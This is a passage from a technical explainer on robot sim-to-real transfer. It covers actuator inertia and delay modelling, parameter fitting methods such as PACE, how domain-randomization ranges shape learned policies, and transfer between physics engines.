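The term τ_comp stands for torques that the drive's firmware adds on its own, for instance to cancel friction or the uneven pull of the motor's magnets. On a single Tytan hip drive, switching these corrections on made the joint behave as if it had 0.0081 kg·m² more inertia, an increase of about 50% over the drive's real inertia of 0.0165 kg·m².

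The equation omits the delay between when a policy issues a target and when the drive acts on it. Bjelonic and colleagues added this delay separately and found it to be 7.5 milliseconds on both ANYmal and Tytan. Delay makes feedback less stable. If a controller applies a spring-like torque based on an angle measured T seconds ago, a moving joint gets an extra torque of roughly kp × T × velocity in its direction of motion, which cancels part of the damping. With a kp of 20 and a kd of 0.5, a delay of 25 milliseconds cancels all of the damping, and without enough friction the joint oscillates instead of settling.

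### Why gears make a small rotor heavy

With a gear ratio of N, the rotor turns N times as fast as the joint. To accelerate the joint, the motor must therefore accelerate its own rotor N times as much, which takes N times the torque. That torque would have been worth N times more at the joint, because the gears multiply it on the way. The two factors combine:

armature = N² × rotor inertia

Tytan's hip has a gear ratio of 5.6, so N² is about 31. Its rotor has an inertia of 0.00036 kg·m² but adds 0.0114 kg·m² to the joint's inertia. With twice the gear ratio, the same rotor would add 0.046 kg·m².

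The effect is much larger in small servos. Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026), in *Around the World*, trained a policy for MiNI-Q, a 270-gram four-legged robot whose servos have a gear ratio of about 353.5, or about 125,000 when squared. The fitted armature is 0.00066 kg·m², while each lower leg link weighs about 1 gram. Even if the link were a rod 10 centimetres long, its inertia about the joint would be about 200 times smaller than the armature. In a simulation with an armature of zero, Isaac Gym's default, a tiny torque would accelerate such a leg very quickly.

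A wrong armature value mainly affects legs swinging through the air. It matters less while the robot stands on a leg, because its joints then have to move the whole body. For ANYmal, Bjelonic and colleagues estimate that the body's share of the inertia is 10 to 100 times that of the legs and drives.

### Policies that failed on hardware

Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained walking and running policies for Minitaur, another four-legged robot. They first simulated its motors as ideal direct-current motors, using the resistance and torque per ampere from the specification. Controllers that worked in this simulation often made the real robot sink to its feet or left it unable to lift them. After the team revised the motor model, the simulated motion matched the measured motion in a test.

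The simulator also had to reproduce two delays. The PD controller ran on a microcontroller and reacted within 3 milliseconds, but the policy ran on a separate computer and typically received information that was 15 to 19 milliseconds old. The simulator therefore stored past observations with their times so that it could give the policy one that was equally old.

ANYmal's joints are harder to model because each has a spring between the gears and the limb. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues replaced the motor equation with a neural network, called an actuator network, that predicts the torque at the joint. They trained it on recordings from the robot's torque sensors and used it in the simulator. Policies trained this way worked on the real robot.

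To test whether the network was necessary, they trained two more policies by the same procedure, one with an ideal motor and one with an analytical model. The analytical model contained the actual control code from the drives, values from experiments and design files, and hand-tuned settings for delay, damping and friction. On the real robot, the limbs shook violently under both policies, which "could not make a single step without falling".

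The analytical model's failure is more surprising, because the team had spent over a week tuning it. They suspected the delay settings, which are hard to fit to every movement because the response time of a joint with a spring depends on the size of the movement. The experiment showed that errors in the motor model alone can make a robot fall at its first step. The analytical model may have had a suitable form but the wrong parameter values, so the experiment didn't show that only a neural network can prevent such falls.

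### Fitting the joints of a hanging robot

Bjelonic and colleagues returned to equations but used a search to choose the numbers in them. Their method, PACE, begins with the robot hanging in the air. If it stood on its legs, unmeasured contact forces at the feet would distort the fit, and the heavy body would mask the effects of the drives. For 20 to 60 seconds, all joints follow chirps, which are oscillations that gradually speed up, while sensors record the joint angles. The legs move symmetrically so that their forces on the body cancel out.

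Each of the 12 joints has four unknown values: armature, damping, dry friction and the sensor offset. One delay for the whole robot brings the total to 49. The physics engine simulates 4,096 copies of the hanging robot at once, each with different values, and all receive the recorded commands. A copy's error is the average squared difference between its joint angles and the real ones. An evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, draws new sets of values near the ones with the smallest errors, and the cycle repeats. The search takes 10 to 24 hours per robot on one graphics card.

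The team used the fitted simulation to train policies that walk without cameras. During training they varied ground friction and terrain, pushed the robot at random and added noise to its sensor readings, but they kept the fitted motor and joint values fixed. Many other teams randomize motor and joint values.

Three policies that differed only in the motor model used for training were tested on the real ANYmal. The first was trained without a motor model, using only the robot's description file, which lists its masses and dimensions. When commanded to walk forward at 1 metre per second, the robot lost control within about 3 seconds and a crane had to catch it, though it could still turn on the spot. The second policy was trained with an actuator network and the third with PACE's fitted values. Both walked at an average of 0.85 metres per second.

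With the robot hanging in the air, PACE matched the real joints more closely than the network, which was off by about 5 degrees at one hip joint, but this did not make the robot walk faster. PACE's clearer advantage is that it needs only about 20 seconds of joint angles. The original actuator network used about 4 minutes of recordings from torque sensors, which many robots lack, and the newer network in this comparison probably used more.

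PACE also qualifies the 2019 result by showing that forty-nine constants were enough for ANYmal once an algorithm set them. The two studies are only loosely comparable, though, because the hardware and the training methods had both changed.

Policies trained in the fitted simulations transferred zero-shot to all three of the team's main robots. The smallest, the 4-kilogram Minimal, climbed 20 standard stairs in 46 seconds. The team also used PACE on more than ten other machines, including a humanoid and two robot hands.

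They report a 32% lower cost of transport for ANYmal as well, 1.27 compared with 1.86. Cost of transport is the energy a robot uses, divided by its weight and the distance it covers. At 1.27, walking one metre takes 1.27 times the energy needed to lift the robot one metre. The earlier value comes from the team's tests of a policy trained with an actuator network. Those tests used an older robot, ANYmal C, while the new ones used ANYmal D. The team had also introduced a reward that penalizes energy losses in the motors. They attribute the saving to straighter knees, which accurate fitting made possible because training no longer needed randomized dynamics. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show how much of the saving came from the fitting rather than the new robot or the new reward.

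The fitted numbers don't always describe the parts they are named after. In tests on a single drive with the firmware corrections off, PACE estimated the inertia to within 2% for the bare drive and 15% with a weight on a lever. But on the complete Tytan, the fitted armature of one hip joint was 0.106 kg·m², about four times the expected 0.025. The team then let the thigh swing like a pendulum and measured its inertia as 0.079 kg·m², compared with 0.023 in the design files. The measurement was rough, with an uncertainty of 0.032, but it suggests that the fitted armature was too high because it made up for a thigh inertia that was too low. The simulated joint would then move like the real one partly because the two errors offset each other.

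### What the recordings can't determine

If kp and kd are also unknown, even perfect recordings may not be enough to find the right values. Without friction, firmware corrections, the sensor offset and the torque limit, the joint equation is

I q̈ + d q̇ = kp × (target − q) − kd q̇

Multiplying a joint's inertia I, damping d, and gains kp and kd by the same number doesn't change how the joint moves. Suppose a joint with I = 0.1, d = 1, kp = 60 and kd = 2 is 0.1 radians short of its target and moving towards it at 1 radian per second. Its acceleration is (6 − 2 − 1)/0.1, or 30 radians per second squared. With all four values doubled, it is (12 − 4 − 2)/0.2, which is also 30. Because no recording of the joint's motion could distinguish the two sets of values, Bjelonic and colleagues leave the gains out of the search and treat them as known.

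They state that this scaling preserves the full joint equation, but they demonstrate it on a version that omits dry friction, the firmware corrections and the torque limit. Including dry friction doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it is also a fitted value and can grow by the same factor. Unknown firmware torques don't remove it either. A known torque limit does, but only if the motion reaches the limit. If the joint in the example starts from rest and its motor can deliver at most 10 newton-metres, the first set of values requires only 6, while the second requires 12, which is more than the motor can deliver.

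An error in the assumed gains matters only when the leg touches something. If the simulated gains are twice the real ones, the search also doubles the inertia and damping, so the simulated leg still moves correctly in the air. On the ground, though, it pushes with twice the real leg's torque at the same distance from its target.

A load of known inertia can fix the size of the fitted motor values, because its inertia can't be scaled along with them. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, attached a bar of known mass and dimensions to a servo and fitted kp, kd and the armature together. In 25 runs from different starting values, each of the three results varied by less than 1%, which shows that the recordings determined one set of values for that model. Those values may still be slightly wrong, because the model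 had no separate terms for dry friction or delay and the three values had to compensate.

Their differentiable simulator calculates how a small change in each value would affect the simulated motion, so the search can move directly towards a better fit. On a recording they had not used for fitting, the average joint error was 8.7 thousandths of a radian with the three fitted values, 7.5 with a small neural network, and 14.2 with a model trained on torque measurements from a test stand. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the test-stand model, because repeated damage to the shaft had forced the team to stop measuring at moderate loads. An evolutionary search for the three values did just as well as the differentiable simulator and took the same time. The differentiable simulator's advantage is in fitting models with many more unknowns, such as the network's roughly 1,200 weights.

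The same team then tested whether better motor values improve walking. They trained two policies for a legged robot called miniPi, without domain randomization. One was trained with fitted values for armature, friction and damping, and the other with the simulated robot model's defaults. In ten runs of 7 seconds each, the first policy covered 1.64 metres on average and veered off by 27 degrees. The second covered 1.12 metres and veered off by 109 degrees. Since only the motor values differed, this is unusually direct evidence that they affect the learned skill. However, the team trained only one policy per model and compared the fitted values with untouched defaults rather than careful manual tuning.

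Flores Alvarez and colleagues faced another ambiguity on MiNI-Q. Once a servo reaches its maximum torque, raising its stiffness, kp, has no further effect, so that part of a recording can't be used to estimate kp. A wrong kp combined with a wrong armature can then produce a similar motion. The team therefore let the search change kp only slightly from the value suggested by the firmware.

Their results show how much a motor model can matter for a very light robot. With gains from the data sheet and firmware but no armature or friction, the simulated joint angles differed from the measured ones by about 0.49 radians, or 28 degrees. The fitted model reduced this error to 0.029 radians at the hip and 0.025 at the knee. The error was 0.019 radians on a servo not used in the fitting, so the fitted values weren't specific to one unit. The policy trained with this model walked on the real robot,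 but the team didn't train another without the fitted values, so they didn't measure how much the model improved walking.

Even with good motor values, the researchers ran into a numerical problem. When they commanded torques in Isaac Gym with a time step of 2 milliseconds, the simulation of the 1-gram links failed, although MuJoCo could simulate them at 1 millisecond. They traced the failure to Isaac Gym holding torque constant over several solver iterations while it computes contacts. They switched to commanding joint angles, which is also the only kind of command the real servos accept.

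### When the equation lacks a term

Fitting can't fully repair a model that leaves out part of the mechanism. In some legged robots, the knee motor sits near the body and drives the lower leg through a parallel linkage, which keeps the leg light. Engineers often simulate such a leg as a chain with one motor at each joint, because closed loops of links require extra constraints and solver settings. They convert angles and torques between the linkage and the chain, but Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms* that this conversion loses part of the motors' inertia.

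In their robot, the second motor controls the angle of the lower leg relative to the body, not relative to the thigh. If the hip swings while the knee stays locked, both rotors have to turn. With hip velocity v₁, knee velocity v₂ and armatures J₁ and J₂, the kinetic energy of the rotors is

½ J₁ v₁² + ½ J₂ (v₁ + v₂)²

The simple chain uses J₂ v₂² instead of J₂ (v₁ + v₂)², so hip motion doesn't turn the second rotor, and accelerating one joint puts too little load on the other. Each motor on this robot has an armature of 0.0162 kg·m². With the knee at 90 degrees, restoring the missing terms raises the inertia at the hip by 40% and makes the coupling between the joints eight times as strong. The motors' damping needs the same correction.

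Hong and colleagues added these terms and a measured correction for the linkage's inertia to an otherwise unchanged chain. In a test without ground contact, the joint-angle error fell by 81%.

In a second test, the robot rocked its body back and forth with one foot on a force plate. The simulated and real rocking speeds agreed to within 5% for every model. But the simple chain's error in the force under the foot was 27.1 newtons, compared with about 10 for the corrected models. A simulation can therefore reproduce a robot's movements and still get the forces on the ground wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about methods such as PACE, which measure a simulation's accuracy only by its joint angles.

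When the robot walked in a circle, its simulated and real velocities differed by 17.3% of the commanded velocity with the simple chain and 9.9% with the full correction. When the team kept the simple chain but widely varied the masses and inertias of the leg links during training, the difference rose to 21.5%. These figures come from five laps per model and measure how well the simulation predicted the robot's velocity, not how well the robot walked.

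### Making the real robot behave like the ideal one

Son, Shkurti and colleagues (2026), in *TAM*, took the opposite approach. They trained policies for a simulated arm without joint friction and then corrected the real arm. A neural network uses the last 12 seconds of joint motion and torques to infer how the real arm differs from the ideal one. It adjusts the commanded torques a thousand times a second so that the real arm accelerates as the ideal arm would.

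In a box-pushing task, the policy succeeded in 84.0% of attempts in the ideal simulation but only 47.6% on the real arm. The correction raised the real arm's success rate to 76.2%. That is an increase from 10 to 16 successes, with 21 attempts per condition, so chance may account for part of it. In a cube-flipping task, with 50 attempts per condition, the success rate rose from 50% to 72%, close to the 73.5% in simulation. The module changes only the torques, not the camera images or the policy, which suggests that much of the sim-to-real gap in these tasks came from the arm itself.

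The correction also relies on assumptions, because the team trained the module in simulation and chose the ranges over which the arms' friction, masses and loads varied. The module can't make the real motors exceed their limits, so the mismatch remains if keeping up with the ideal arm takes more torque than a real joint can deliver.

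## Who sets the ranges in domain randomization, and how do they shape the policy?

Bjelonic and colleagues trained their walking robots with a single set of fitted motor values. Most teams are less certain of their values and use domain randomization. An engineer sets a range for each uncertain quantity, such as the friction of the floor or the mass of the trunk. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a value from every range for the engine to use, so the policy is trained on thousands of slightly different robots and floors.

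The policy trains only on values within the ranges, so whoever sets them decides which conditions it has to handle. The ranges also affect how hard a robot grips, how cautiously it walks, and whether it learns the task at all.

### Maximizing an average

Training with domain randomization looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

Here ξ is the list of simulation parameters for one episode, and R(π, ξ) is the policy's expected total reward with those parameters. The distribution p determines how often each combination comes up, and E is the average over all of them. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses the case where p is uniform, so that every value in a range is equally likely.

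In domain randomization, the distribution of simulation parameters expresses an engineer's assumptions about what the world may be like. If the engineer lets the friction coefficient vary uniformly between 0.5 and 1, values near 0.55 and 0.95 are equally likely in training, and 0.49 never occurs. A quantity without a range keeps the same value in every episode, as if the engineer knew it exactly.

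Maximizing average reward is also a choice. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, contrast it with robust control methods that prepare for the worst case. A policy trained to maximize the average can fail under rare conditions if the behaviour that fails there earns more reward under common ones.

### How a range changes a grip

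Suppose a robot hand holds an object weighing 10 newtons between two fingers, each pressing with force N. By Coulomb's law, each finger can support at most μN, so the hand keeps hold of the object only if

N ≥ 10/(2μ)

With a friction coefficient of 1, a force of 5 newtons is enough. A coefficient of 0.5 requires 10 newtons, and a coefficient of 0.2 requires 25.

A policy that can't sense slipping has to use the same force every time. If the friction coefficient ranges from 0.5 to 1 in training, a grip force of 10 newtons never fails there. On a real object with a coefficient of 0.4, that grip supports only 8 newtons, so the object falls.

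The engineer could widen the range to between 0.2 and 1, which raises the required force to 25 newtons. But if the object breaks above 20 newtons, no grip can hold it when the coefficient is below 0.25. The best constant grip is 20 newtons, which drops the object in one episode out of sixteen. If the range ran only from 0.1 to 0.2, every attempt would fail, and a reward for holding the object would give the policy nothing to learn from.

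A policy that senses slipping can start with 5 newtons and tighten its grip until the object stops moving. For friction coefficients spread evenly between 0.25 and 1, it would use about 9 newtons on average instead of 20. But training favours this behaviour only if it earns more reward. With a range from 0.5 to 1 and a reward that depends only on holding the object, squeezing with 10 newtons every time already earns the maximum reward. Adapting earns more than this fixed grip if the reward penalizes force, or if some of the rough objects would break at 10 newtons.

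### From sensor noise to a robot hand

Researchers randomized simulations well before the current methods of reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, a group at the University of Sussex bred robot controllers by artificial evolution, which repeatedly keeps and varies the most successful candidates. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise a simulation should contain. They measured the sensor and motor noise of Khepera, a small wheeled robot, and evolved controllers with no noise, the measured amount and twice that amount. Over thirty runs, they judged by eye that simulated and real behaviour matched very well when the simulation used the measured amount.

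Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, made a more general argument, which separates the parts of a simulation that correspond to something real from "implementation aspects", which only fill gaps so that the program can run. For example, a real sensor might return readings between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The program has to pick a number in that interval, and its rule for doing so may have no basis in reality. If the rule changes randomly from trial to trial, a controller that depends on it will sometimes fail, so evolution will favour controllers that don't depend on it.

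Jakobi hypothesized that, with enough variation of this kind, a controller that succeeds reliably in simulation will transfer to a real robot no matter how inaccurate the simulation is. His evidence came from simple tasks, such as steering a robot towards a triangle and away from a square. He acknowledged that the hardest step is noticing which parts of the simulation are implementation aspects.

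Tobin and colleagues popularized the name "domain randomization" in 2017. They varied textures, lighting and camera positions in rendered images so that a network trained on them could locate real objects. In 2018, Peng and colleagues randomized the dynamics for a robot arm that pushed a puck across a table. OpenAI did the same that year for a robot hand that turned a block. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI drew friction and joint damping uniformly from continuous intervals.

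These later projects mostly used randomization for a different purpose from Jakobi's. Their engineers varied real properties, such as friction and damping, because the values were uncertain. Jakobi also wanted to vary things that exist only in the program.

A policy trained on a narrow range can sometimes work outside it. Antonova and Cruciani (2017), in *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, trained a policy to swing a tool to a chosen angle in a robot's gripper. They varied friction by only 10% during training, but in simulation the policy succeeded 40% of the time when they changed friction by 250 to 500%. In 30 real-robot trials with each tool, it succeeded about 93% of the time with the tool they had modeled and 83% with one made of a different material.

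Policies trained in V-REP, a more detailed general-purpose simulator, failed completely on the same robot, which swung the tool in random directions or dropped it. Antonova and Cruciani blame V-REP's assumption that the arm and gripper respond almost instantly and precisely. Their own simulator included delayed and noisy responses. The two simulators also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that modeling the robot's response well can matter more than using wide friction ranges.

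### The ranges in recent humanoid projects

Engineers now often measure what they can and randomize the rest. In *Booster Gym*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sent commands to the joints of the Booster T1 humanoid and timed how long they took to start moving. The delay was 9 to 12 milliseconds, and the policy needed less than 1 millisecond more to compute its output. In training, they varied the delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds. The measurement showed roughly where the range should lie, but they chose how far to extend it on either side. They also randomized masses, joint friction, ground friction and several other quantities, for which their paper gives no ranges.

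Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, give a fuller account for TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. They compared three sets of ranges:

| Quantity | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground friction, relative to default | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
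| Link masses, relative to default | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Armature, relative to default | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Joint damping (N·m·s/rad) | 0–1.5 | 0–2.9 | 0–4.0 |
| Motor torque constant | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay (ms) | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–15 |

The team set the simulation's default values using system identification and the manufacturer's specifications, so those values have some basis in the hardware. The widths of the randomization ranges are a matter of judgement, because the team took the ranges from an earlier study and adjusted them to balance robustness against accuracy.

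The simulated robot's mass ranges from about 60 to 140 kilograms. This range is much wider than the uncertainty about the real robot's weight, which can be measured on a scale. It makes more sense as general practice in coping with errors, including errors unrelated to mass.

Other teams express their uncertainty with different ranges. *CrossBFM* (2026), which trains one system for several humanoids, varies foot friction from 0.3 to 1.2, adds or removes up to 3 kilograms at the pelvis, and scales motor strength by up to 20% either way. Its motor range resembles TOCABI's, but its mass range is far narrower.

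Engineers also change what they randomize after seeing a robot fail. *HuMBLE* (2026) reports that the ankles of a Unitree G1 humanoid behaved too stiffly when a policy first ran on the hardware. The team then added rougher terrain to the training, presumably because a stiff ankle tips the robot on uneven ground. For another humanoid, Atlas, they randomized joint friction because its ankle linkage tended to stick. They call the transfer zero-shot, but what they saw on the G1 still influenced the next policy through the ranges they chose.

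In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the torque and speed limits of the Booster T1's motors and calculated the armature from the gear ratios and rotor inertias. They still randomized ground friction, controller gains, trunk mass and terrain. Their method explicitly allows for revising the randomization ranges and training again when a policy fails in another simulator or on the robot.

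### Letting a program choose the range

Several methods calculate the distribution instead of relying on the engineer's guess. BayesSim (2019) and DROPO (2022) fit it to recordings of the real system.

BayesSim runs the simulator many times with parameters drawn from a broad starting distribution. A neural network learns from these runs to infer which parameters could have produced a given motion. Given a recording of real motion, the network returns a probability distribution over the parameters, which the engineer can use to train the policy.

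For each step of a recorded movement, DROPO puts the simulator in the recorded state and applies the recorded action, repeating this with many parameter values drawn from a distribution. It then adjusts the distribution's centre and spread to make the real next states as probable as possible among the simulated ones.

In 2019, OpenAI used a different method to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Training begins with a single value for each parameter. From time to time, the program sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. It then moves that edge outwards if the policy succeeds often enough, or back if the policy fails too often.

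DrEureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a large language model to propose the ranges. The language model first writes a reward function, and the system trains an initial policy with it. The system then changes one physical parameter at a time to find the values at which this policy still works. The language model uses these limits and its general knowledge to propose several sets of ranges. The researchers train a policy with each set and test the policies on the real robot.

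These methods would set different ranges in the grip example. If every recorded object had a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 0.6, a fitted distribution would concentrate there and leave the hand unprepared for anything more slippery. OpenAI's method might start at 1 and lower the edge to about 0.25, where the force needed to hold the object is enough to break it. It would find that limit from the policy's performance, without using measurements of real objects. A language model might account for wet glass being slippery, but it would have no measurements of the objects in a particular warehouse.

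| Method | What the range reflects | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting to recordings (BayesSim, DROPO) | The objects and movements in the recordings | The parameters, the recordings and the form of the distribution |
| Widening during training (OpenAI) | What the policy can currently handle | The parameters, starting values, success thresholds and step sizes |
| Language model (DrEureka) | General knowledge and the limits of an initial policy | The parameters, the instructions to the language model and the tests on the robot |

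Fitting also helps when recordings can't separate two parameters, such as a motor's stiffness and armature, because a fitted distribution can keep together values that jointly fit the recordings. Drawing each value independently from its own range also produces combinations that don't fit. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends identifying the important dynamics first and then randomizing around the remaining uncertainty, with dependencies between parameters.

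### Too little and too much

Tests in simulation alone can't show that the randomization ranges are too narrow. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomization survived about as often in simulation as the policy trained with it, though its simulated test was easier because the researchers had turned off both randomization and artificial sensor noise. On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomization caused strong vibrations, and the bicycle fell over immediately. Those policies had also been trained without the sensor noise, so the comparison can't show whether varied physics or noisy readings prevented the falls.

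Very wide ranges can make a policy overcautious, as in the grip example, where the policy squeezed every object hard in case it was slippery. Cha and colleagues tested different range widths on TOCABI. The typical error in forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with the reference ranges, 0.27 with the wide ranges and 0.35 with the narrow ones. Sideways and turning accuracy hardly changed.

The increase from 0.20 to 0.27 fits the idea that wide ranges reduce accuracy, but the narrow ranges reduced it more. Training used Isaac Gym and the test probably used MuJoCo, so the narrow ranges may not have covered the differences between the two engines. The result supports the reference ranges for this robot and test, but it doesn't establish that they are best on hardware.

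Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) write in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that excessive randomization makes policies conservative and that engineers have therefore abandoned it in favour of careful system identification. The researchers work at Apptronik, which makes the humanoid Apollo, and at the University of Texas at Austin. They cite earlier research on two-legged robots for the claim about conservatism. They didn't train policies with different ranges, and they report no measurement of how randomization affected Apollo.

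Their account of current practice is also too sweeping if it means randomization in general. *Booster Lab*, *CrossBFM* and *HuMBLE* all used it in 2026. More accurately, many engineers now reserve it for what they haven't managed to measure.

Apollo is the case study for a different argument, that a realistic simulation can itself hinder learning. At the start of training, a policy tries random joint targets. A large robot needs stiff joints to hold itself up, so even a small random change in a target requires a lot of torque.

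Morgenstein and colleagues derive that the necessary stiffness is proportional to mass times length. Doubling all of a robot's dimensions multiplies its mass by eight and its length by two, so the stiffness must increase sixteenfold. Motor torque grows with volume, so it increases only eightfold. The same random change in a joint target then uses twice the share of the available torque, so the motors reach their limits sooner.

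To avoid this, the team first trained Apollo in Isaac Lab with a deliberately unrealistic model that had soft position control, no joint friction, no delay, and no limits on torque or joint speed. During this stage, a second network learned to predict the robot's next pose. The team then trained a new policy in a detailed MuJoCo model that they had checked against the hardware, and rewarded it for following the predicted poses. The new policy ran on the physical Apollo without further training.

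The case study shows that a robot can learn a movement under unrealistic dynamics and then relearn how to produce it under realistic ones. But the team didn't compare this procedure with training directly in the MuJoCo model, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### When randomization is enough, in theory

Chen and colleagues (2021) give conditions under which a policy trained with domain randomization is guaranteed to do well. They treat the simulator as a set of possible environments and assume that the real one is among them. The policy isn't told which one it is in. Its sim-to-real gap is the difference between the highest total reward possible in the real environment and the total reward it earns there.

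Over H steps, a bad policy can have a gap proportional to H because it may lose reward at every step. For M possible environments, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap of the best randomized policy grows no faster than

D × √(M³ H log(MH))

D is a limit on the average time needed to get from any state to any other with suitable actions. Since the bound grows roughly with the square root of H, the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. The policy can use early steps to learn how its environment behaves and later steps to apply what it has learned.

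This requires memory. A single observation may not distinguish a slippery floor from a rough one, but the last few steps often can. Fujinami and colleagues give a small example in which memory makes the difference between success and failure. A position x changes according to

next x = a × x + u

where u is the controller's push and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without a push, x grows in both cases, and if a is negative it also switches sides at every step. Suppose the controller sets u = k × x. It then needs a + k to lie between −1 and 1, and no value of k achieves this for both systems.

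A controller that stores the previous position can instead use u = −0.21 × previous x. Starting from 1, with no correction on the first step because there is no previous position, the first system goes through 1.1, 1.0 and 0.87. The second goes through −1.1, 1.0 and −0.87. Both then settle towards zero. Two steps without control multiply x by 1.21 whether a is positive or negative, so the same correction works for both systems and the controller never needs to identify which one it is in.

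Mistakes must also be recoverable. Chen and colleagues' analysis requires D to be finite; otherwise, the gap can grow in proportion to H. Breaking the object in the grip example violates this condition because no later action can repair it. If a policy learns about friction by squeezing too hard, the object is already broken by the time it can adjust its grip. Starting gently is safer, provided that the hand can stop a slipping object before it falls.

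With continuous ranges, the distribution must also produce environments close to the real one often enough. Chen and colleagues' bound gets worse in inverse proportion to the probability of drawing such an environment. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) points out that this probability becomes exponentially small with many parameters and uniform draws. For example, if a useful draw has to fall in the right quarter of each of six ranges, about one draw in 4,096 is useful. If the engineer doubles the width of all six ranges, that falls to about one in 262,144.

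These are guarantees for the worst case, and a real policy may do much better. Many parameters have little effect on a given task, and a strategy learned on one floor may work on quite different ones. The proofs also assume that training finds the best possible policy, which no practical algorithm guarantees. Even so, they explain why a wider range isn't automatically safer. It's more likely to include the real robot's parameters, but the policy spends less of its training on values close to them.

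### What no range can include

A range can vary only a quantity that the engine represents. Cha and colleagues show this by rearranging the equation of motion. Changing the parameters changes some of its terms. If all these changes go on the side with the motor torque τ, the other terms keep their standard values:

standard terms = τ + extra torque(state, ξ)

Each draw ξ therefore acts like an extra torque on the joints. The engine's formulas determine how this torque can depend on the robot's position and velocity, and the draw sets only the values of their parameters. Randomization can reproduce a difference between simulation and reality only if some draw produces the matching torque.

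If a joint acts partly like a spring, no range of damping values can reproduce the spring's effect. With a stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian, the spring exerts a torque of 25 newton-metres when the joint is held still 0.1 radians from its resting angle, while damping produces no torque unless the joint is moving.

Cha and colleagues added such springs to the simulated TOCABI after training and commanded it to walk at 0.8 metres per second. With the standard randomized policies, the robot collapsed in two of three cases and made no progress in the third. These policies were already weak in this test, averaging only 0.42 metres per second without the springs. The contact test was also severe, with soft, rough ground and feet of a different shape and mass, and all three robots fell within 6 seconds.

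Randomizing friction has the same limitation. Changing the coefficient makes a four-edged friction pyramid larger or smaller, but friction still depends on direction in the same way, so a policy can rely on that dependence in every episode. The pyramid's corners are an implementation aspect in Jakobi's sense. To keep the policy from relying on them, developers would have to vary the pyramid's orientation or shape, or train across engines with different contact laws. Practical limits also rule out randomizing some settings, such as the softness of contacts, which Cha and colleagues note users often can't change during training.

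Their alternative replaces most of the ranges with small neural networks with random weights. In half of the simulated copies, each episode uses a new network, which adds joint torques and body forces that depend on the robot's state. The resulting policies kept walking on the simulated soft ground and averaged 0.36 metres per second with the joint springs. On hardware, both methods worked on a laboratory floor. On a 6-centimetre gym mat, the robot fell with every policy trained by standard randomization and stayed upright with every policy trained by the new method.

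The new method still depends on human choices. The team limited the added torque to 50 newton-metres per joint and the added force to 80 newtons. They also kept a range for the delay. They designed the networks to produce no output when all inputs are zero, because they assumed that simulation and reality differ least when the robot is motionless, unpowered and touching nothing.

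## Does a policy trained in one engine work in another?

Randomizing parameters doesn't change the form of an engine's laws, but switching engines can. In a test called sim-to-sim transfer, researchers run the trained policy in a second engine, with the same robot and task and no further training, and measure how much worse it performs. The test puts no hardware at risk, so teams often run it before trying a policy on the real robot.

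A policy that exploits the weak directions of a friction pyramid loses this advantage in an engine with a round cone, and its score drops. The drop shows that the policy relied on something that differs between the two engines, but not which engine is closer to a real floor, because both are approximations. A policy that scores well in both engines may still rely on an error they share, such as a motor that responds without delay.

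Testing a policy in a second engine is more informative if somebody has compared that engine with the real robot, as Morgenstein and colleagues did with their MuJoCo model of Apollo.

### Early results on simple tasks

In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) tested seven learning algorithms on five standard exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They used existing versions of each exercise for different engines. For each combination of exercise, algorithm and engine, they trained 100 policies that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They then ran every policy 100 times in each version of its exercise.

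Policies often transferred between engines in only one direction. In a pendulum exercise with a maximum score of 200, policies trained in PyBullet, the Python version of Bullet, averaged 182 in PyBullet but 2.4 in MuJoCo. Policies trained in MuJoCo averaged 199 there and 112 in PyBullet. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that MuJoCo is the best engine for learning skills that transfer, but they compared it only with PyBullet, so their result doesn't show how it ranks against other engines.

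The size of a loss also depends on the baseline. It is fairer to compare policies tested in the same engine, because their scores come from the same version of the task. With another algorithm, policies trained in MuJoCo scored 105 on the pendulum in PyBullet, a large loss compared with the 175 scored by policies trained in PyBullet. Compared with the 17 that the MuJoCo policies scored in MuJoCo, the same 105 would look like a large gain.

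Some of the failures can't come from the contact law. OpenAI Gym, a collection of training exercises, uses hand-written equations to simulate a pole hinged to a cart on a rail. The pole touches nothing, yet policies that scored 193 out of 200 in Gym scored 18 in PyBullet. The two versions must differ in some other way, perhaps in the force behind each action or the order of the observations. The researchers did find such a difference for a four-legged robot called Ant. Most of the observations in its PyBullet version are dummy variables, so a policy trained there wasn't trained on much of the input it receives in MuJoCo.

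### A robot that swings in one engine and drifts in another

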